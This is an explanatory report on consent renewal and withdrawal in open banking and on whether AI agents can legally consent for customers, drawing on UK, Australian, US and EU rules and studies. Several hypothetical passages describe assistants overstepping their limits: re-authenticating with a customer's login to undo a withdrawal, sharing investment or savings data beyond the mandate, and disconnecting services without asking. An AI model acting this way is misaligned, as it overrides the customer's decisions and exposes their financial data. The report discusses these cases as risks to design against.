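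The two studies can be reconciled, since people may like the idea of a reminder but still dismiss one that interrupts them while they are checking their spending. The warning about fatigue is a prediction, because neither study tested whether real customers' attention declined when they received a notice every 90 days.

### Should an agent renew automatically?

Under the old UK rules, an agent could have done little to renew consent without the customer's bank login or the customer's help with the security check. Customers now reconfirm by answering a question on the app's own screen, which software can do easily, though its answer might not legally count as the customer's consent.

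There is a good case for letting the agent answer renewal requests. Open Banking collected examples of missed renewals that cost people money. An app that moves savings into a current account to prevent an overdraft stops working, and the customer pays the overdraft charge. An accountant loses access to a business's accounts just before a tax return is due. A mortgage lender that made an offer four months ago can't do its final income check, and the purchase stalls. These customers have already decided what they want and only have to repeat that decision. At Boskovich's provider, most of the people who stayed renewed late, so an agent could have prevented a gap in their service.

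One argument for keeping the cut-off is that people can forget they are sharing data. In its response to the FCA's proposal, the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021) argued that some friction is desirable and that the cut-off protects inactive customers and those less confident with technology. It accepted that 90 days might be too short and proposed extending the period to six months or a year. Customers would then have to act only once or twice a year to keep the service, but the bank would still remind them every 90 days of the terms of the sharing and how to stop it.

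An agent that always renews consent removes the hassle of renewing, but also the chance to reconsider. Some people might use that chance, since some app users in the LSE interviews began thinking about deleting their apps once someone asked them about data sharing. Automatic renewal also makes mistakes harder to notice, because nothing draws attention to a permission that continues by accident. When a permission lapses by accident, the app stops working and the customer can reconnect, though they may have to set it up again from scratch.

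The Consumer Panel's argument is therefore strongest for apps that people have stopped using, and weakest for services such as overdraft protection, where the lapse itself harms the customer. The old rule treated both alike because banks counted only the time since the last authentication. An agent might also know whether the person had opened the app since the last renewal, which is the distinction Data61 recommended for notices. It would need to interpret this evidence carefully too. Savings app users told Marketing Means that they liked having the app put money aside in the background, so months without a login could mean that the app was doing what they wanted.

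Designers have to decide when an agent should ask the person about renewing consent, and what it should do if the person doesn't answer. Under both the UK's old rule and its new one, sharing stops if the person doesn't answer. An agent with a general instruction to keep things connected would take the lack of an answer as a reason to continue, so someone who had forgotten about an app would go on sharing data with it.

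## Can people withdraw consent, and what does withdrawal stop?

If a person ignores a renewal request, data sharing usually stops. Stopping it at any other time takes a deliberate act. Many people would delete the app, but that doesn't withdraw consent, and the company's servers may still hold an access token and can continue to use it. Even a proper withdrawal may not affect data the company has already stored, passed on or fed into an AI's memory.

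### How people expect to stop sharing

Whitley and Pujadas asked the 191 people in their LSE survey what they would do if they no longer agreed to an app's terms. 77.4% said they would uninstall the app, 73.1% would permanently delete their account, and 19.9% would contact customer support. The question was about a non-financial app, so the answers don't show how many users of a budgeting app would do the same. However, many of the finance app users interviewed for the same study believed they could revoke consent by no longer using the app.

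Many interviewees assumed that the app would keep the data it had already collected. One described sharing as a "one-way street". Another expected the company to delete his passwords but not the "numerical data", which he thought would mean little to anyone else. One believed the law barred companies from keeping data they no longer needed, and another didn't know whether he could make them delete it. Interviewees were also reluctant to ask the company, and one expected reaching the right person by phone to be "a nightmare".

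In the recall tests set out in the Data Standards Body's *CX metrics*, Australian researchers accepted "Stop it in the app" and "notifying the Bank" as ways to end data sharing, but marked "I would delete the app" wrong. The participant whose score they labelled average had answered "deleting my account". That mistake is more reasonable, because a company might well close the bank connection when a customer closes their account, but the customer has to trust the company to do it.

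The largest surveys on this come from The Clearing House, a US payments company. *New Research Reveals Most Consumers Unaware of Financial Data Collection Practices* (2019) reports a survey of 3,967 bank customers, of whom 1,999 used financial apps. Only 21% of the app users knew that apps have access to their data until the user revokes their bank username and password. *2021 Consumer Survey* (2021) covers 4,019 people, including 2,013 app users, and gives the full range of answers.

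| How long users think an app can access their data | Share of app users, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Until they revoke their credentials | 23% |
| Until they close the app | 22% |
| Until they delete the app | 15% |
| Always | 21% |
| Don't know | 19% |

Thirty-seven percent thought that closing or deleting the app would end its access. Those who answered "always" were also wrong, but their mistake would not falsely reassure them. The question suits screen-scraping, where changing the bank password locks the app out, but customers whose apps use tokens can end access without changing their password.

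In the same survey, 23% of app users said they were "extremely aware" that an app may keep access to their information indefinitely after they delete the app. Some of the other 77% may have been fairly aware, but when reporting similar questions, The Clearing House describes everyone who didn't answer "extremely aware" as largely unaware or as not knowing.

The company also has an interest in the results. Its owners in 2019 were 24 financial institutions, which compete with many of these apps and may benefit if customers distrust them. Participants learned about the apps' practices as they answered the questionnaire, and the share who felt confident about data privacy fell from 73% to 50% by the end, so the figures on trust are hard to use. The figures on deleting apps are more believable because they fit what the LSE and Australian researchers found.

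In the UK, the 90-day reconfirmation gives some protection to people who delete an app without withdrawing consent, but an assistant that reconfirms automatically would remove that protection. If the assistant can detect that someone has uninstalled the app, it should ask whether they also want to stop the data sharing, since most of the LSE participants would have uninstalled an app to stop it.

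### Two dashboards in the UK

The bank's counterpart to the app's consent dashboard is called the access dashboard. Each app and each bank has its own dashboard, so someone with two apps and accounts at three banks could have five to check.

Withdrawing in the app has the wider effect because it ends both the customer's agreement to share the data and the bank's authorisation. Under Open Banking's *AIS Consent Dashboard* (2025), a customer who presses "Disconnect" should see only one screen about the consequences before the app cancels the connection. The app must then tell the bank to delete its record of the consent as soon as practically possible. The guidance also advises banks to notify the customer directly, for example by text message, which gives the customer evidence that the app passed on the cancellation.

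Withdrawing consent at the bank ends the app's access to the customer's data but doesn't end any other arrangement between the customer and the app. Open Banking's *AIS Access Dashboard* (2026) requires the bank to advise customers to contact the app about the cancellation and its consequences. A paid subscription, for example, would presumably continue until the customer cancelled it.

The bank's page may also show a connection as "Active" when the customer has failed to reconfirm consent in the app, because the bank doesn't receive that information. An agent that relied on the bank's page alone could report that an app was still collecting data when it was no longer allowed to.

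Ipsos MORI's 2017 research, quoted in Open Banking's *Consent & Data Sharing Management* (2024), found that customers clearly expected revoking consent at either the bank or the app to be enough to end the interaction. Revoking it at either one does stop new data from being shared.

People also had trouble finding the dashboards. In Open Banking's research, many people didn't understand names such as "Permissions", "Accounts" and "Logins". "Accounts" could mean bank accounts or the customer's account with the app, and Open Banking regards "permission" as jargon. Its guidance now prefers "open banking connected accounts" in the app and "open banking connected services" at the bank. People thought "settings" was the logical place to look, but several banks had put the page under "profile", which tested badly. Both dashboards should be no more than two clicks from the home screen.

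Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers use either dashboard. The closest figure comes from the Australian Banking Association's *Release of Strategic Review into roll-out of the Consumer Data Right* (2024), in which the consultancy Accenture found that customers had ended or let lapse more than half of data-sharing arrangements during 2023. Because it combines the two, the figure doesn't show how many people decided to withdraw, and only 0.31% of bank customers were using the system at the end of that year. The association also had reason to emphasise poor results, since banks had spent about $1.5 billion on the system since 2018.

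### How long it takes to withdraw

In 2019, Data61 published tests in which 20 people tried withdrawal screens. The first ten used a mock-up of a home-buying service called First Home Guide. Researchers told them the service had suffered a data breach and asked them to remove its access to their bank data. Five used the service's dashboard and five used the bank's. The researchers measured how long each person took to find the right page, understand the consequences and receive confirmation.

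The first six participants rushed to stop the sharing, then went back to find out what stopping it would mean. Their median time was 2 minutes 20 seconds. The researchers asked the next four to understand the consequences as well. Only three of their times were recorded, with a median of 1 minute 48 seconds. Thinking about the consequences first may save time, but three results are too few to show this, and one of them was the slowest in the round.

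The other ten participants used a mock-up of MyData, a single app that showed all their data sharing. The published median time is again 2 minutes 20 seconds, but the ten individual times give a median of 1 minute 46 seconds, so the first round's figure was probably copied by mistake. People also felt more in control with the single app, rating it a median of 7 out of 7, compared with 5 for the separate dashboards.

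Real customers would probably take longer. The participants were all university-educated, aged 23 to 33 and comfortable with technology, and the researchers paid them to take part. They also had an urgent reason to withdraw, whereas someone who has forgotten a budgeting app may have no reason to think about it. An agent could help most by noticing the forgotten connection and telling the customer about it.

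In its 2022 research, the Data Standards Body found that people valued being able to withdraw at any time, and some said it gave them the confidence to proceed. They cared less about being told at that stage how to withdraw or what would happen if they did. If people agree to share data partly because they can withdraw later, it matters whether withdrawal does what they expect.

### What happens to data already shared

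A person who withdraws consent may want data sharing to stop, the company to delete what it has stored, other companies that received the data to be told of the withdrawal, and any summaries or AI memory based on the data to be cleared. In the UK, which of these happens depends on where the person withdraws.

| What the person may want | Withdrawing in the app | Withdrawing at the bank |
|---|---|---|
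| New data stops | Yes | Yes |
| The app deletes stored data | Only data it no longer requires, "where appropriate" | The customer has to contact the app |
| The app tells companies it shared the data with | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| The app clears summaries and AI memory | Depends on the app | The customer has to contact the app |

Open Banking's guidance requires the app's confirmation screen to explain what will happen to data the app has already collected. Australia's amended rules go further and require dashboards to let people choose to have the company delete data it no longer needs (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). If the company doesn't generally delete such data, the Data Standards Body requires it to offer this choice before the final withdrawal step. An agent that clicked straight through to "stop sharing" could miss this choice.

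Most participants in Australian research expected companies to delete their data when the sharing ended, according to a now-retired guideline from the Data Standards Body. The Data Standards Body recommended making deletion the default, but the government left this out of its final rules, so people still have to ask for it. The Australian Treasury's *Summary of consultation outcomes* (2024) explains that most respondents feared deletion by default would harm their business models and make it harder to develop products.

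If people who withdraw consent don't ask the company to delete their data, it may de-identify the data and keep it. In Data61's report, Chris Culnane, a privacy researcher at the University of Melbourne, argues that this is not equivalent to deletion, because the company keeps something of value indefinitely. He also doubts that de-identification works for a single departing customer, because it depends on hiding each person among many others. Pooling the records of many former customers would partly answer that objection, but the company would still have their data.

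It is also hard to prove that a company has deleted everything. Culnane notes that a regulator could search a company's systems for leftover data but might miss copies the company had moved elsewhere. Participants wanted proof of deletion. The Data Standards Body's marking scheme counts "They say deleted but who knows" as a correct answer about what happens to old data, which is probably as much as most customers can know.

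### Other companies and AI memory

An app may have passed the data to other companies before the customer withdrew. Open Banking says the app's dashboard should list those companies, what they receive and why, how long the sharing will last and, if possible, how to stop it. Stopping this onward sharing may disable a minor feature or the main service, so an agent needs to find out which before it acts.

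In the US, the company that links the app to the bank may also have a copy of the customer's data. Plaid, one such company, has a portal where people can disconnect an app or remove their financial data from Plaid's systems. These are separate actions, so a customer who disconnects an app may leave data with a company they had barely noticed. Only 20% of app users in The Clearing House's 2021 survey were "extremely aware" that apps might use a third party to obtain their data.

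AI can add another company to the chain. In one of FDX's examples, a financial app's agent sends a customer's raw transactions to an outside company's language model to be categorised. The bank has no agreement with that company, and the bank's dashboard would probably not list it. FDX prefers that the agent send the model only a merchant code to categorise, which also leaves less data to delete later.

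In FDX's example of AI memory, a customer revokes an app's access to their bank account after the app's agent has put six months of transactions into a vector store, a database that represents information as lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The agent searches this database whenever the customer asks a question, so even after losing access to the account, it can describe their spending habits from summaries it made earlier.

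Deleting the original transactions would not remove those summaries. If the app had labelled each summary with the bank connection it came from, it could find and delete the right ones. But one summary might combine transactions from two banks with something the customer said in a chat. If the customer disconnected only one bank, the app would have to delete the whole summary or rewrite it from the remaining information.

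In Australia, when people choose to have their data deleted, that choice also covers data derived from what the company collected, according to the Data Standards Body's *CX Guidelines v1.4.0*. This seems to include an agent's summaries, though the company can delete only the ones it can find. FDX's technical standards have historically not covered deletion. FDX has not decided whether AI agents require new standards or whether to leave the matter to contracts and regulation.

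Some people will want an agent to keep what it has learned after they withdraw its access to their data. For example, a person who changes banks may want to disconnect the old account without losing a year of budgeting history. An agent shouldn't assume that a request to disconnect a bank is also a request to delete everything it knows about the person's finances.

### Withdrawing while agents are at work

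Withdrawal is harder when several agents are already using the data. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop with 30 experts. They warn that one instruction can set off a long chain of actions, and that each step makes it harder to trace who is responsible. A person supervising the work may see only the final result, and another company may hold the logs they need.

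Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a cheaper mortgage. The assistant collects a year of transactions from the bank and gives them to a second agent, which works out what the person can afford. A third agent, run by a broker, starts applying to lenders. The person then changes their mind and disconnects the bank. The assistant's next request for data fails, but the second agent already has a copy and can finish its calculations. The broker's agent sends another application. None of this breaks the bank's rules, because no agent has collected any data since the person withdrew.

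To stop the work, the assistant would have to send a cancellation to every agent that received the data, and each of those agents would have to pass it on. The assistant and the other agents can only do this if they record where they sent the data. Jenkins and colleagues warn that logs kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. But a log for this purpose could record that the broker's agent had received 12 months of transactions without storing the transactions. Cancellation could not undo every step, since a lender that had received an application would already have read it.

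An assistant might also undo the withdrawal by accident. If it had been told to keep an account connected, it could treat the lost connection as a fault and try to repair it. Under Open Banking's guidance, a bank can restore a connection that the customer cancelled at the bank once the customer has authenticated again. An assistant with the customer's login details might be able to authenticate by itself.

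### Steps for a complete withdrawal

An agent that wanted to disconnect a budgeting app completely would need to do roughly the following, assuming that the law lets it withdraw on the person's behalf:

1. Ask whether the person wants only to stop new data or also to delete what the app already has.
2. Check the dashboards of the app, the banks and any company that links them, and list every connection.
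3. Find out which services depend on the data, and save any records the person will need.
4. Stop any tasks that are using the data, and cancel any instruction to renew or reconnect.
5. Request deletion if the person wants it, and then disconnect in the app.
6. Check that the connection has ended at the bank, and cancel it there if it hasn't.
7. Ask the app to clear its summaries and AI memory, and to tell other companies that received the data.
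8. Delete the agent's own copies of the data, including anything in its memory, but keep a record of the withdrawal.
9. Tell the person which steps the agent has confirmed and which it has only requested.

After a data breach, the agent should cancel access at the bank before taking the other steps, because the bank can stop the flow of data even if the app is slow to respond.

The agent can check for itself that a connection has ended, but it has to rely on the company to say whether it has deleted the data, so it should get the answer in writing. Open Banking's research found that people prefer to get an email confirming a revocation as well as a message on the website.

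### When withdrawal is a mistake

An agent can also withdraw consent too readily. Suppose it disconnects every app that a small business owner hasn't opened for three months, including two that work without being opened. One is a bookkeeping service that collects the figures for a tax return, and without it the business misses the filing deadline. The other belongs to a lender that monitors the business's bank account as a condition of its credit line. When the data stops, the lender might freeze the credit line or review its terms.

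How easily the agent can repair its mistake depends partly on where it withdrew consent. If it cancelled access at the bank, the owner may be able to restore the connection by authenticating again. If it disconnected in the app, the app will have told the bank to delete the consent, so the owner will probably have to repeat the whole consent process. Deleting the data is the hardest to reverse, because the app could collect old transactions again as far back as the bank made them available, but could not recover the notes and categories the owner had added.

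An agent that only suspects a connection is no longer needed should not start by requesting deletion. Cancelling access at the bank is safer but can still do lasting harm, because a lender may not restore a credit line, and a tax authority may not cancel a penalty, after the account is reconnected. If a service might depend on the data, the agent should ask the owner before disconnecting anything.

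## May someone else, or a machine, legally consent for a person?

The steps for a complete withdrawal depend on the law letting an agent act for the customer. The law usually allows this when the agent is a relative, a solicitor or a company, but software is harder to fit into the existing rules. Data protection and payments law also set conditions for consent that an instruction such as "keep it connected" may not meet. Existing schemes tend to let intermediaries refuse or withdraw permission more readily than grant it.

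### What agency law asks

Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. The software in these examples is better called an assistant, to avoid confusion with this legal meaning of "agent".

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, gives the main test for an agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to do so. The authority extends to whatever the principal's objectives require, as the agent reasonably understands them when it acts. English courts reach similar results by asking what authority the principal gave expressly or by implication.

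Suppose a client tells a human bookkeeper to keep a budgeting app connected. The bookkeeper would have authority to renew the connection after 12 months, unless they had learned that the client had deleted the app. They probably would not have authority to give the app access to the client's investment accounts. A sensible bookkeeper would phone the client before doing that, since guessing what the client wants is less reasonable the easier it is to ask.

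Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that an agent has authority. Suppose a customer names an assistant as the manager of their account in the budgeting app's settings, but privately tells it never to share investment data. If the assistant shares the data anyway, the app may be entitled to rely on the approval. An agent can't create apparent authority through its own claims, so the app has much weaker grounds for relying on an assistant that merely says it has permission.

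A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. A customer who finds out about the investment accounts and keeps using the tax feature without objecting may have ratified the decision. A customer who never opens the dashboard has not, because ratification generally requires knowing the important facts.

Agents also owe their principals loyalty, so they may not act for the opposing party in the same deal unless the principal knows and agrees. An assistant run by the budgeting app would have this conflict.

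### Where software fits

The *Restatement* requires both principal and agent to be persons, which includes companies, and its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On this view, either the assistant is the customer's tool and its click counts as the customer's own, or the company that runs the assistant is the customer's agent and uses the software to do the job.

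Whether the law treats the assistant as a tool or the company as the customer's agent matters when the assistant makes a mistake. If the assistant is a tool, the customer may be bound by the approval and have to bring a claim against the company for a faulty product. If the company is an agent, it owes the customer loyalty and care, and it is liable for exceeding its authority. A company can try to avoid these duties by describing its product as a tool in its terms of service, but a court need not accept that description.

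US statutes already give some legal force to what programs do. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 52 states and territories have enacted. Under the Act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. The Act attributes what these programs do to people, so they are not agents in the traditional legal sense. It lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, but this is little help when their own assistant made the mistake.

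Courts have also had to decide whose state of mind counts when a program makes a trade. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute between Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a firm whose program had traded at about 250 times the market rate. The court judged what B2C2 knew by what its programmer had known and expected when writing the program. This works for a program that follows fixed rules. But the people who built a general AI assistant had no expectations about one customer's investment accounts, so there may be no human whose understanding a court could test for reasonableness.

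Companies have had little success blaming their software. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued in effect that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about refunds, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. But that chatbot acted for the airline, so the case doesn't settle what happens when software acts for the customer.

### When consent is valid

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, consent must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. It requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. The company relying on the consent must be able to prove it was given, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

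The GDPR lets parents consent to online services on behalf of younger children but has no equivalent rule for adults who want someone else to decide. One reading is that adults don't need such a rule because ordinary agency law already lets them act through others. The opposing reading is that consent must express the wishes of the person whose data it is, so an assistant's prediction of those wishes doesn't count as consent.

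The requirement to be informed is harder still to meet. Under the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a person should know at least who will use the data and for what purposes. Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Let any authorised budgeting app read my current account for up to a year." This instruction is fairly careful, but the person still doesn't know which company will get the data. When a human attorney signs for someone, courts commonly treat the attorney's knowledge as the principal's. It is an open question whether they would do the same when a language model has read the privacy notice.

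A budgeting app may not need GDPR consent for its main service, though. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in 2020 that the "explicit consent" in payments law is a contractual agreement, separate from consent under the GDPR. An app can usually process the data because it needs them to perform its contract with the customer. The question is then whether an assistant can make or change that contract, which is easier to answer under agency law than whether it can give GDPR consent. GDPR consent is more likely to matter for extras such as marketing.

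Payments law poses a different obstacle. An assistant with the customer's password and access to the codes on their phone could pass strong customer authentication, but the bank would have checked only that the assistant had the credentials. Customers also have a duty to keep those credentials safe.

*The Mills Review* (Sheldon Mills, 2026), a study that the FCA's board commissioned from an outgoing regulator, concludes that open banking requires a human to click "approve". Mills argues that this model cannot work for an agent that acts days or weeks after receiving its instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation for transactions by agents.

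### Consent through intermediaries

Several countries already let people manage their data through someone else, but none of the schemes below was designed for an assistant that decides by itself.

| Scheme | Who may act | For which decisions | Proof | Use or refusal so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: authorised agents | A person or business the consumer chooses | Opting out of data sales; access, correction and deletion | Signed permission | Regulator fined Honda in 2025, partly for obstructing agents |
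| India: account aggregators | Companies licensed by the central bank | None; they pass on the customer's decisions | A standard digital consent record | Over 100 million people had linked accounts by September 2025 |
| India: consent managers | Companies registered with the data protection board | None; people give, review and withdraw consent through them | Registration, plus records of each consent | Registration was due to open in November 2026 |
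| Germany: recognised consent management services | Services recognised by the federal data protection commissioner | Storing and passing on cookie choices | Official recognition | First service recognised in October 2025 |
| Australia: nominated representatives and secondary users | Adults named by a business or account holder | Granting and managing data sharing | An instruction to the bank | Treasury consulted on simplifying nomination in 2024 |
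| US: section 1033 | A third party the consumer authorises | Obtaining bank data for up to a year | A disclosure signed by the consumer | Court injunction suspended the rule |

California gives intermediaries real power, mostly to refuse data sharing on a consumer's behalf. An authorised agent with signed permission can tell a company to stop selling someone's data. For requests to see, correct or delete data, the company may also ask the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the agent's permission directly. Honda asked for that confirmation for opt-outs too, which the rules don't allow, and was fined $632,500 for this and several other failings.

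California's definition of consent allows a guardian, a conservator or someone with power of attorney to agree to data use on a person's behalf, but it doesn't mention authorised agents. So consenting for someone seems to require a much more formal document than refusing for them, which takes only signed permission.

California also comes closest to letting software act with legal effect. A browser can send a signal called Global Privacy Control to every site its user visits, and businesses covered by the law must treat it as a request not to sell or share that person's data. The user doesn't have to know anything about the site. This works because the signal has one meaning and a mistaken opt-out is easy to reverse. A signal giving general consent would let companies the user had never heard of obtain their data, and the user couldn't take it back.

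India's account aggregators, the largest of these systems, pass on requests for consent but leave the decision to the customer. When a lender asks for a customer's bank statements, the aggregator shows the customer the request. If the customer agrees, the data pass through encrypted so that the aggregator can't read them. The consent record sets out what the customer is sharing, with whom, why and until when. India's newer consent managers will extend the idea beyond finance. They must act as fiduciaries, which means putting the person's interests first, and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies requesting data.

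Germany's consent services aim to reduce the number of cookie banners. Each service stores a user's decision about a particular site and sends it to that site on later visits. It doesn't apply the decision to new sites, and websites can choose whether to take part. Storing decisions avoids most of the difficulty over informed consent, because the user made the original choice, but it saves much less effort than an assistant that could decide about sites the user had never visited.

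Australia is the clearest example of one person granting access to another's bank data. A business must name a human to manage its data sharing, because a company can't go through the consent steps itself. Individuals can tell their bank to treat someone with privileges on their account, such as an extra cardholder, as a "secondary user" who can share data from it. In both cases the bank knows about the delegate before they share any data. Banks would find it easier to accept an AI assistant if they knew about it in advance too, but the Australian rules are written for adult humans.

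Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule, a budgeting app could therefore request data as a customer's representative if the customer signed a disclosure and renewed the authorisation every year. In August 2025 the bureau reopened the rule and asked whether "representative" should cover only those who owe the consumer a fiduciary duty. If the bureau adopted that definition, an AI company that described its assistant as a mere tool might have no right to request the data.

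### Letting a friend or relative in

People who need help with money can already give someone a power of attorney, or sign a third-party mandate that lets a helper operate their bank account, but many don't. Barros Pena's team cite a survey of unpaid carers in Australia in which 15.4% had a lasting or enduring power of attorney and 18.7% a third-party mandate. More often, people hand over a bank card and PIN or share their online banking password, partly because the formal arrangements offer full access or none. Doing so breaks the bank's terms and can remove their protection against fraud, much like giving an assistant one's login details.

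*Pick Someone Who Can Kick Your Ass* (Barros Pena, Kursar and colleagues, 2021) tested something much more limited. For 90 days in 2019, 14 people in the UK who said they had a mental health condition used Toucan, an app that read their bank account through open banking. It sent a text when their balance fell too low, or when a day's spending or a cash withdrawal went above a set amount. Users could share these alerts with an "ally", who received no figures, only a suggestion to get in touch. The ally couldn't see the account or move money.

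The researchers interviewed the users before and after the trial, sent them two questions a week and gave them paper diaries. They also interviewed eight allies at the end. Users and allies began to talk about money more often and with less stigma, and users reported thinking more about their spending. The trial was small and had no comparison group, the users had volunteered to test the app, and one of the researchers was its founder, so the trial is better evidence of what people look for in a helper than of whether Toucan worked.

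Users chose only people they trusted, but they also considered whether they could discuss difficult subjects with the person, and whether the person understood their illness, was good with money, and already had too many worries. One man chose his sister as his ally, and she thought this was because his illness had affected his wife too directly. Another user wanted somebody who would ask, "what the hell are you doing?" An AI assistant that always approves what its user seems to want would not challenge them in this way.

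Helpers also knew things that bank records don't contain. One woman said her daughter knew which day she went shopping, so if an alert reported more than £100 of spending while her mother was ill in bed, the daughter would know to cancel an Amazon order. Toucan's alerts didn't give allies the amount, so the daughter would have had to ask.

Choosing a suitable person didn't guarantee that they could help. One user chose a professional care worker because she found it easier to discuss money outside the family, but the worker's employer banned contact with clients by mobile phone, and the user never set up an ally in the app.

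Barros Pena and colleagues sort financial helpers by how much information they receive and how much power they have to make transactions. Toucan's allies had little of either, and people with power of attorney have a lot of both. Neither measure fully covers delegated consent, because an assistant might be unable to make payments and see very little of the account itself, but still be able to share all of it with third parties.

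### The law in late 2026

The UK has done the most to prepare, but it still has no legal form of delegation, only a plan and a set of expectations. Mills found that the UK has no standard way for a consumer to give an AI agent limited authority across different financial services, and no register of the companies that run agents. A bank that receives a request from an agent can't easily tell whether the agent is an impersonator.

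Mills recommended that the FCA consider leading work on a framework that sets minimum conditions for agents. Each agent would need valid instructions from the consumer, a link to an identity, and a mandate that others can verify, including its scope, limits and how to revoke it. Of four ways to develop the framework, Mills favoured writing standards as part of open finance, which would extend open banking to savings, investments, pensions and insurance. The disadvantage is that agents may arrive before open finance does. Making such a mandate verifiable is a separate technical problem.

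In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). That month it joined the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators in a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). The four regulators wrote to ministers in November. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open".

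The FCA then published its expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. They should also plan how the customer will get help if something goes wrong. Firms can't avoid regulation by calling themselves technology providers, because regulation depends on what their agents do. An assistant that explains bank statements could need authorisation if it starts arranging loans.

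Nolan reports that the European Commission's 2027 work programme includes plans to withdraw the Financial Data Access Regulation, the EU's main plan for wider access to financial data. The 2023 proposal would have let customers share data from savings, investments, insurance and pensions, and the Commission estimated its economic benefits at €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion a year. Without it, for a customer in the EU, the request for investment accounts in FDX's example would depend on what the broker and the app had agreed. Nolan argues that this favours large technology companies, which find it easier to negotiate such deals.

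In the US, Nolan notes, big banks obtained the injunction that suspended the section 1033 rule. The statute is still in force, but without the rule, representatives have no working federal procedure to follow. A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, says independent agents could help people get past manipulative screens. She also warns that agents could let platforms control what people do, a danger that a duty of loyalty would address.

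Canada has chosen FDX to write its technical standards, but neither Canada nor FDX's consultation has settled who may consent for whom. Sandle adds that "write access", which would let outside companies take actions as well as read data, is still to come.

### Who answers for a wrong consent?

Suppose the customer in FDX's example finds out that the assistant gave the budgeting app access to the investment accounts, and objects. Four parties could be responsible.

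The customer may be bound by the assistant's decision if a court treats the assistant as a tool, or if the customer led the app to believe that the assistant had authority. The company running the assistant could be liable for carelessness, breach of contract or exceeding its authority, but its terms may limit that liability. The customer would also have to show a loss. If nobody misused the data, the main loss is that a company knows what the customer owns, which is hard to put a price on. The GDPR allows compensation for non-financial harm, but the customer must prove that harm.

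In Europe, the budgeting app may have the weakest position, because a company that relies on consent has to prove it. If the app can show only that some software pressed "approve", it may have had no right to the data. This gives apps a reason to ask for evidence of the assistant's authority before accepting its answer, even though they benefit when the answer is yes.

The broker's position is less clear. Banks and brokers have generally been able to rely on a properly authenticated approval. Now that the FCA expects firms to consider what an agent is allowed to do, a customer might argue that the broker should have checked the agent's permissions, although no common system exists for doing so.

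Regulators have been firmer about who answers to them. The FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm built its AI or bought it, and Richard Nevinson of the UK's data protection regulator said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). A firm therefore can't blame its software, but these statements don't establish which of several companies should pay a customer.

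Payments law is more developed, but it also has gaps. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. The law firm Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on agents that exceed a customer's spending limit, but suggests that the reimbursement rules might indicate how regulators would treat them. No equivalent scheme covers data sharing, and a bank can't undo the disclosure of someone's pension balance the way it can refund a payment.

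Uncertainty about liability could keep agents from consenting for customers before any court rules on the question. Mills expects that a firm unable to tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake will ask the customer to confirm every step. The customer would then have to approve requests on a screen again, and the agent could only remind them to do so.

Customers of general AI assistants may have nowhere to complain. The Mills review found that about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the review, adds that customers may not know whether to blame the financial firm, the model's developer, the platform or their own agent. It advises firms to record who the customer and the agent were, what the agent did and which mandate was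 in force when it acted. If the mandate covered "my current account only", the customer could use that record to show that the assistant had exceeded it, but a customer who had said only "keep it connected" would have to argue about what those words meant.

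## How can a person's intention be turned into limits an agent can follow?

To write a mandate, a customer has to decide things that people usually leave unsaid. Existing formats can record most of these decisions, and a bank could use ordinary software to check many requests against them. A mandate for a general assistant is harder to write because the assistant's purpose can change with every question.

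### What a goal leaves open

Suppose a customer tells an agent, "Keep my budget app working." Like "keep it connected", this covers a routine renewal. Then the app, which reads one current account, changes its forecasts so that they need savings data too. Two customers could give this instruction and want different things, since one would say the app had stopped working and expect the agent to share the savings account, while the other would rather lose the forecasts.

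Many different permissions would achieve the customer's goal. The agent could share one account for 90 days or every account indefinitely, and sharing everything is more likely to keep the app working. An agent given only the goal therefore has a reason to share too much.

*Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes limits on tasks from limits on resources. "Keep my budget app working" describes a task, while "transactions from my current account" describes a resource. The paper recommends starting with resources, because software can list accounts and types of data and check them exactly, whereas a language model may interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently depending on the context. Limits on resources also hold even if someone tricks the agent.

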